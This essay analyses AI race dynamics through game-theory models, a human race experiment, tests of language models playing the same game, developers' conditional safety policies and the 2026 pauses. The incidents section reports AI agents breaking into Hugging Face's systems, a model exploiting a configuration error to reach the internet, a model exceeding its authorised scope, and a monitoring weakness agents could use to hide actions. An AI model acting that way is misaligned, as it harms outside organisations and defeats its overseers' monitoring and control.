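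A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns a profit of exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. If *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3, a firm that advances by 1 while its rival stands still increases its profit by 65 percent, because exp(0.5) is 1.65. If both advance by 1, each firm's profit rises by 22 percent, because exp(0.2) is 1.22. Of the 65 percent, 22 percentage points are an absolute gain and the other 43 are a relative gain.

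Suppose both firms start level with safety and each earn 1 a year. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate *m* is worth 1/(*r* − *m*) today, where *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income.

- If both pace, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), so each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).
- If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, but a disaster may end them. If it arrives at rate *λ* a year, each firm is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

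Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if *r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) is no larger than *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*), which simplifies to

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth that it gives up. If the danger increases as AI gets further ahead of safety, *λ* is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. With *g* = 0.5, the right side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so both firms do better by pacing if the effective hazard of racing is at least 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster in the first year.

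This shows only that both firms would like the slow plan better than the fast one. Either might still gain by breaking it. Suppose the hazard is 0.2, the discount rate is 0.3, and each firm has to choose one speed forever. Each firm is then worth:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Firm races | 6.7 | 3.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms race and end up with 3.3 instead of 5. If the rival kept pacing regardless, a firm would gain by racing as long as the hazard was below (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.25.

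But firms can react to each other. Suppose each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other speeds up. If they see each other's progress immediately, a firm that starts racing gets only 3.3, because its rival starts racing too, so it does better to keep pacing and get 5. Fudenberg and Koh show that when capabilities are visible at once, a hazard of 0.1 is enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

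But racing is still an equilibrium at that hazard. If two firms are level and one is going to race, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the more capable AI. A firm with a lead can avoid the danger for a while by staying level with safety until its rival catches up. But it gives up growth at a rate of (1 − *g*)*α* by doing so, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.25.

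This gives three regions. Below 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.1 and 0.25, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 0.25, pacing remains an equilibrium but constant racing does not. The middle region is the most frustrating because the firms may be stuck in a race that both want to end. Neither can end it alone, but they might end it together if each could convince the other that it would slow down too.

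Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms that pace give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.04 and 0.1. This assumes the firms start near the safety threshold. If AI is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means years of lost growth while the danger remains, and the leader may prefer to keep racing.

### What secrecy does to an agreement

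Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a developer may speed up for some time before a rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement not to race can build a lead during that time and keep it even after its rival starts racing.

With the numbers above, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.2 if the lag is at most about 4.6 years. The limit falls to about eight months at a hazard of 0.12 and about four months at 0.11. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Transparency wouldn't help at hazards below 0.1, and above 0.25 the firms can sustain pacing with any lag.

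Outside evaluators would shorten the lag by working within a company and reporting on its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an organisation that could do this. But Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Information helps developers keep an agreement. Without one, a developer may only learn from it how much safety it has to give up to win.

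Fudenberg and Koh assume that an unreleased AI model creates no danger, which is doubtful if a developer already uses it for research. They also assume that there are only two firms, that both know the hazard, and that safety progress doesn't depend on what the firms spend. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.05 and the other thinks it is 0.3, they will disagree about whether pacing has any benefit. On the other hand, the firms in the paper care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. People who also care about the victims would have more reason to slow down.

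### Conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each fits into the payoff table above.

- High trust: each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate, which is the 5.0.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose too much, so the 1.8 should be higher.
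- Low advantage: a company that exploits the other's cooperation doesn't gain much, so the 6.7 should be lower.
- Shared downside: both do badly if neither cooperates, so the 3.3 should be lower.

With the payoffs in the table, no amount of trust makes pacing the better choice if the firms choose only once. Even a firm that is certain its rival will pace gets 6.7 by racing and 5 by pacing. If the advantage fell so that racing alone was worth only 4, a firm would pace if it was at least 60 percent confident that its rival would too. If pacing alone was also worth 3 instead of 1.8, 25 percent confidence would be enough. Companies that want to cooperate may therefore have to make cheating less profitable before building trust helps much.

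Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this is true, and they warn that assuming it can be self-fulfilling. A manager who expects every rival to cut corners has a reason to cut them first. They add that ordinary incentives for safety, such as reputation, lawsuits and regulation, seem weaker in AI than in most industries. One reason is that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't avoid a dangerous one or pay extra for a safe one.

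### Three developers and a common rule

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much faster three competing developers would go than if a rule bound them all. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing to use for making its AI more capable, uses 5 percent for safety, and serves customers with the rest. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any developer wipes out the future value of all three.

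| | Share of computing for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

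A share of 0.06 percent still allows a developer some computing. Gan assumes that each developer's computing doubles every six months, so after 69 months it has about 2,900 times what it started with, and 0.06 percent of that is more than all the computing it had at the beginning. But the last row of the table shows that if politicians or shareholders will tolerate only a year's delay, even a rule that everyone obeys leaves nearly an even chance of catastrophe.

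The racers go so fast because finishing even a month later lowers the value a developer can expect. Gan assumes that each developer keeps some value even if another wins the commercial prize, and that the prize is worth three times that value. If a developer keeps 1 whatever happens and has a one-third chance of a prize worth 3, its expected value is 2. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 0.05, or 2.5 percent. Receiving its money a month later reduces it by another 0.25 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

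When one of the three developers waits a month, it removes only a third of the danger that would disappear if all three waited. Its rivals also benefit from that third, but it doesn't count their benefit. This is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on others. A developer that waits alone loses 2.75 percent, so it would wait only if the danger removed by a joint delay were worth at least three times that, or about 8.3 percent. If all three wait together, nobody's chance of winning changes and each loses only 0.25 percent. A developer deciding alone therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the three would demand together.

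The contest for the prize and the hazard externality multiply each other, so it is hard to say how much of the race each one causes. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the 6 percent chance under a common rule. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and the contest explains the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. In a version where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average. By this average, the contest is the main cause of the race only if racing is very dangerous.

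One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts research to 0.06 percent of its computing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. If the other two didn't react, they would still produce two-thirds of the original danger, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 61 percent. They do cut their research, but only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing, because they are still competing with each other.

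Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that covers safety audits but sets no limit on speed. He finds that it wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before by going faster. If the audits led every developer to use 25 percent of its computing for safety instead of 5 percent, the racers would use all the rest for capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall by 21 points, to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. The audits might still be worth having, but developers would use part of the extra safety to go faster. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

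These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what real developers are doing or of how dangerous AI is. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing into capability research, then chose how much a head start matters so that the model would produce that share. The model therefore shows how valuable a head start would have to be for developers to race at that speed, but it can't show that the prize makes them race.

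No value of a head start produces such a race if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though he argues that the chance should be higher in a race at full speed. The finding that a rule for everyone achieves more than one developer's restraint is much easier to believe than the figures of 69 months and 6 percent, because it depends only on all developers sharing the danger and on rivals continuing when one holds back.

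### When competition makes products safer

Competition doesn't always reduce safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies firms that buy access to a language model and use it to serve customers. For example, several travel agencies might use the same model for their booking chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the mistake damages the reputation of the agency that runs it. An agency that trains its chatbot further has fewer accidents and lower costs, so it can take customers from the others.

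Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profits, because some of its gain comes at its rivals' expense. The same relative gain makes developers race, but here it motivates spending on better training data. Vinge expected competition to favour the more dangerous machine, but in Tsoy's model it favours the safer one because the firm that sells an unsafe product pays for the accidents.

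The company that supplies the model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it has to bargain with each one over fees and gets only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little. Stronger competition can also reduce total spending on safety by cutting the agencies' profits. Tsoy considers only fairly small accidents, such as a chatbot offending customers, which drives them away from the agency that uses it. In a catastrophe that harms everyone, the careful agencies suffer as well.

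### Size, share and duration of the prize

A larger prize doesn't necessarily make racing more attractive. If every profit in Fudenberg and Koh's model were ten times as large, racing and pacing would both be worth ten times as much, and the boundaries of 0.1 and 0.25 wouldn't change. In Gan's model, too, nothing changes if the prize and the value that losers keep grow by the same factor, because a catastrophe destroys both. A larger prize does make racing more attractive if the loss from a catastrophe doesn't grow with it. A company can lose only what it owns, so its shareholders' loss grows with the prize. A government's loss includes its citizens' lives, whose value doesn't depend on the size of the AI market. A larger prize could therefore lead a government to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse.

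The share that the runner-up loses has a much stronger effect. In Gan's baseline, this share is half of the total value at stake. If it were a quarter and nothing else changed, racing developers would put 8 percent of their computing into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. At three-quarters, they would race as fast as they could, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model works in a similar way, and they suggest lowering it through joint projects and shared technology. Owning part of a competitor should help too, although Google has a large stake in Anthropic and still competes with it.

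If firms can observe and respond to each other, a large relative gain can make pacing better than racing. When *β* rises from 0.3 to 0.45 in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's progress comes almost entirely at the other's expense. Racing together then earns them so little that pacing becomes better at a hazard of 0.025 instead of 0.1. But the upper boundary stays at 0.25, so firms that are already racing can remain stuck over a wider range of hazards, with more to gain from an agreement but no easier way to reach one.

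The runner-up's loss depends largely on how long the leader stays ahead. In Gan's baseline, a developer with a year's head start on two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. With a head start of seven weeks, the median time a model has spent at the top of Epoch AI's index, the chance is 36 percent, barely above the one-third it would have with no lead. If a head start counted half as much as Gan assumes, racing developers would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always an advantage, because followers can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes with customers and regulators.

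Gan's most radical way to shorten a lead is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and in the model they all slow down to the pace set by the common rule. Real developers that publish usually delay and keep some work secret, which leaves them a lead. Publication would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

A race can continue even when leads are short. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies keep hurrying to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small. A developer with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Close competition among today's developers could therefore keep all of them under pressure, even if no single victory is worth much.

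The pressure would be greatest if developers expected short leads to become permanent, for example because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Each would then have the most to lose by waiting near the end of the race, when Gan also assumes the danger is greatest. In his 18-month race, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

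## How people and companies act when a rival may get ahead

A game theorist can work out what a developer should do if it calculates correctly and cares only about its own payoff, but real people misjudge odds, imitate each other and sometimes give up money to avoid a risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race by paying members of the public to compete for a small prize and offering them a faster but riskier way to win it.

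### The rules of the game

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each participant represented a technology company and competed against one anonymous opponent. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice and progress. Safe development moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

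Each player earned 1 for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The prize was much larger than these amounts: whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 each.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was

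maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds).

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players each faced a risk based on their own choices, and losers faced none.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the tie, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once earns 8 + 2.4 from the rounds and wins the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. In the 90 percent group, where the risk is highest, that player has a 10 percent chance of a setback, which lowers the expected total to 99.4, still about 40 more than always choosing Safe.

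| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Expected total, maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 109.3 | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| 9 | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

A lead of half a step is enough to win, so a second Unsafe round adds only 1.4 to the player's earnings while increasing the risk of losing them. In the 60 and 90 percent groups, the best plan against this rival is to choose Unsafe exactly once. But a real rival can also choose Unsafe once to catch up, and the two may then keep choosing Unsafe in response to each other. If both always choose Unsafe in the 90 percent group, each can expect to earn only 6.8, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

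### What the players did

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. If two players in the 90 percent group both chose Unsafe in the same five of nine rounds, each could expect to earn 32, little more than half of what they would have earned by always choosing Safe.

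The higher rate in the 10 percent group suggests that people responded to risk when the contrast was big enough. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant in a regression that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

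Players' willingness to take risks didn't explain their choices either. Before the race, each player had picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing Unsafe would then have about a 70 percent chance.

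The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again than players who were behind. Players usually got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders included many people who were inclined to take risks anyway. The researchers also hadn't planned these analyses in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely.

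A player usually falls behind because the opponent made an Unsafe move, so it is hard to tell whether the player is reacting to being behind or to the move itself. The results fit fear of losing, but they also fit a simple habit of responding in kind.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. Human players chose it 56 percent of the time.

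The models also varied less than the human players from one race to the next. Pham and colleagues used a program to group races with similar sequences of moves, and it found eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, but nearly every race by the two Claude models fell into two of them. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is closer to what a player who calculated carefully would do than anything the human groups did.

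But a single instruction could greatly change a model's behaviour. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let an AI agent decide how much testing to do might therefore get a very different policy by switching models or rewriting one line of the prompt.

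It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model from Alibaba. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but could work out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Newer models presumably do better, but the researchers didn't give this test to the seven models that played the game. Several of those were also small, cheap versions, so their extreme choices may be due more to the model and the prompt than to competition.

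### From a £2 prize to a frontier developer

Nobody can estimate from this game how often OpenAI or Google would cut corners. Someone playing for £2 may take a gamble they would refuse with a company at stake, or may be less tempted than a manager who could win a fortune. Players also couldn't talk, sign an agreement, sue each other or damage their reputations. Every player had a rival, and unsafe development paid more in each round even apart from the prize, so the researchers can't say how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival.

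The biggest difference between the game and a real AI race is who gets hurt. In the 90 percent group, a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe did best by losing on purpose. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe eight times finished half a step behind and kept 16.6 with no risk, compared with an expected 6.8 for a tie. Falling behind would not protect a developer from an AI catastrophe that hit everyone. The players therefore had a reason to hold back that developers lack, and they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. However, their choices could hurt nobody outside the game, which may have made some of them less careful than they would be with other people's lives.

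People take risks when their rivals do, and this is the result most likely to apply to an AI arms race. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written a version of this response into their safety policies.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic used to promise caution whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) repeated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original text, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work couldn't keep up.

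Anthropic dropped this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February. In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

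It now makes commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, Anthropic will be at least as careful as they are and will delay if necessary.
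- If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic roughly defines "highly capable" AI as AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

Suppose Anthropic and a careless competitor are both a month away from such an AI. Anthropic has no significant lead, and the competitor has no strong safety case, so neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies. A race would be most dangerous in this situation, which is also a likely one, since the median model to top Epoch AI's index has stayed there for only about seven weeks. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it hasn't promised to.

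The change is good evidence that rivalry weakens caution, because Anthropic gives rivalry as its reason and still promises to delay when no rival is close. Rivalry may not have been the only reason. Anthropic also says its old lists of required safeguards had become too rigid, and a promise to pause becomes harder to keep as models approach the dangerous level, with or without competitors. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this explanation is oversimplified but not wrong, and reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

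People also disagree about how firm Anthropic's old promise was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes it as a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, replies that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the discussion of the post on another forum, a critic answers that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start if it had meant one. The critic has the better argument about what readers would have understood, because a right to change a policy is different from a policy that already permits the company to go ahead.

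OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe dangers, sets two danger levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. Under the section on "marginal risk", if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

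The reasoning is that if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. That is true, but a second unsafe model gives criminals another chance when the first one fails. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a careless competitor's score 50. OpenAI could drop to 51 but no lower, so two companies with this rule couldn't keep undercutting each other. But a single company without the rule could lead all the others to lower their safeguards almost to its level.

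Both policies resemble the behaviour of the players who copied their opponent's last move. Copying keeps developers cautious only if both start out careful and can see what the other is doing. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. A policy contains only what a company is willing to put in writing, so the company's behaviour during an emergency is better evidence.

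### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, was at the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

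On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones to check the models' behaviour. It said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

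OpenAI's new monitoring permanently takes up some of its computing. The company estimates the amount at about 20 percent of the computing being monitored. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that computing for research.

The second pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

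Two weeks and 11 days add up to 25 days, about half of the seven weeks that a model typically spends in the lead. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, though OpenAI didn't stop everything and couldn't have known in advance how much time it would lose.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says the company had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier, so it clearly had other reasons to stop.

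### Releases that companies held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent with this fault that was asked to tidy up a customer database might also change the passwords.

Shelving the model is better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result before any customer had used the model. The decision may also have been expensive, given GPT-6.2's poor reception that autumn. Nobody can know whether the shelved model would have sold better, especially if it had done something its customers hadn't allowed.

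Meta delayed one of its Muse models too. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited safety and security concerns in September, while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. This is the weakest of the cases, because Meta's models had trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company whose model isn't good enough yet would rather describe the delay as caution. If Zuckerberg's account is right, Meta slowed down over safety and security concerns while it was behind, which is the opposite of what Fernández Domingos and Han expect.

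### Why they stopped

A secure lead can't explain any of these decisions, because none of the three companies had one. This is a serious problem for the simple view that nobody can risk stopping while a rival keeps going.

Incidents explain the pauses best. OpenAI paused within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face and again after the September escape, and Anthropic acted after finding its own breaches. A company can pause for safety and still want to compete, just as a car factory that stops the assembly line when a robot injures someone still wants to sell cars. OpenAI's concern about Astra was partly a forecast, but it was much easier to take seriously after other models had just broken into a real company.

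Liability probably added to the pressure. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and any that suffered damage might sue. Continuing to train in the same environments after learning of the problem would have weakened OpenAI's position in court. Another breach would also have come at a bad time for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither company has given lawsuits as its reason, so this is an inference from their incentives.

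Concern for its reputation best fits OpenAI's decision to shelve the release. Businesses give agents access to their email, code and customer records, so an agent that goes beyond its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. OpenAI had the same reason to hold back the release as a travel agency has to fix a chatbot that gives bad legal advice.

In each of these cases, much of the harm would have fallen on the developer, as it did on the winner in the experiment. A harder test of a developer's caution is a danger that falls mostly on other people and gives no warning through smaller accidents. If a developer with a rival close behind stopped for several months because of such a danger, that would be much stronger evidence that competition leaves room for caution, but none of the 2026 cases comes close to that.

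OpenAI was thinking about competitors even during the August pause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters there was an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Expecting rivals to build equally dangerous models can give a company reason to improve its defences, but also to hurry back to training.

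OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training. On 22 October, three weeks after it did so, METR and the safety group Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

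## Who calls it a race, and what the claim is used for

In the £2 experiment, both players could see exactly how far the other had got. A senator voting on an AI bill can't see China's progress that way, so she relies on what officials, companies and researchers say about it. If they convince her that China is about to overtake the United States, she will want to hurry whether or not they are right. The advantage people expect from AI can therefore drive a race even if the real advantage is small.

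### One rival, many requests

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". As Arbel and Tokson note, it opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance", and it calls for removing regulatory barriers. Senators from both parties used similar language at a hearing that May. The Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum goes further, saying the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

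Companies have used the same claim to support very different requests. Most of the examples below come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The last column is an inference from each organisation's business.

| Who | What they asked for | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI, a data company | More Pentagon spending on AI | Military contracts |
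| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | No law requiring safety tests in California | Lower costs for AI companies it invests in |
| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws | Fewer rules for Meta |
| OpenAI | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI, freedom to train on copyrighted works | Cheaper training and more customers |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports to China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
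| Nvidia, which designs AI chips | Looser export controls | More chip sales |

Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win the AI race, but they want opposite policies on selling advanced chips to China because they disagree about what winning means. If it means reaching AGI first, selling 100,000 advanced chips to a Chinese company helps a rival. The same sale keeps a customer if winning means having the world run on American technology, as Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks put it. Saying that there is a race doesn't help anyone decide between these views.

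The same split appeared over open-weight models in July 2026. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were catching up through illicit distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Amid talk of a ban on open models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter arguing that American leadership depended on keeping them unrestricted.

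People arguing against AI regulation also cite China in contradictory ways, some because it has too little regulation and others because it has too much. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, in which the head of the company DeepMedia warned against copying China's regulations.

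Some people who speak of a race want more control over it. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and laments that only money and physical limits hold them back.

### How companies promoted the idea

Transformer traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

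In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, and some of its officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead permanently. The Trump administration also talked of a race, but mainly to argue for deregulation. In 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

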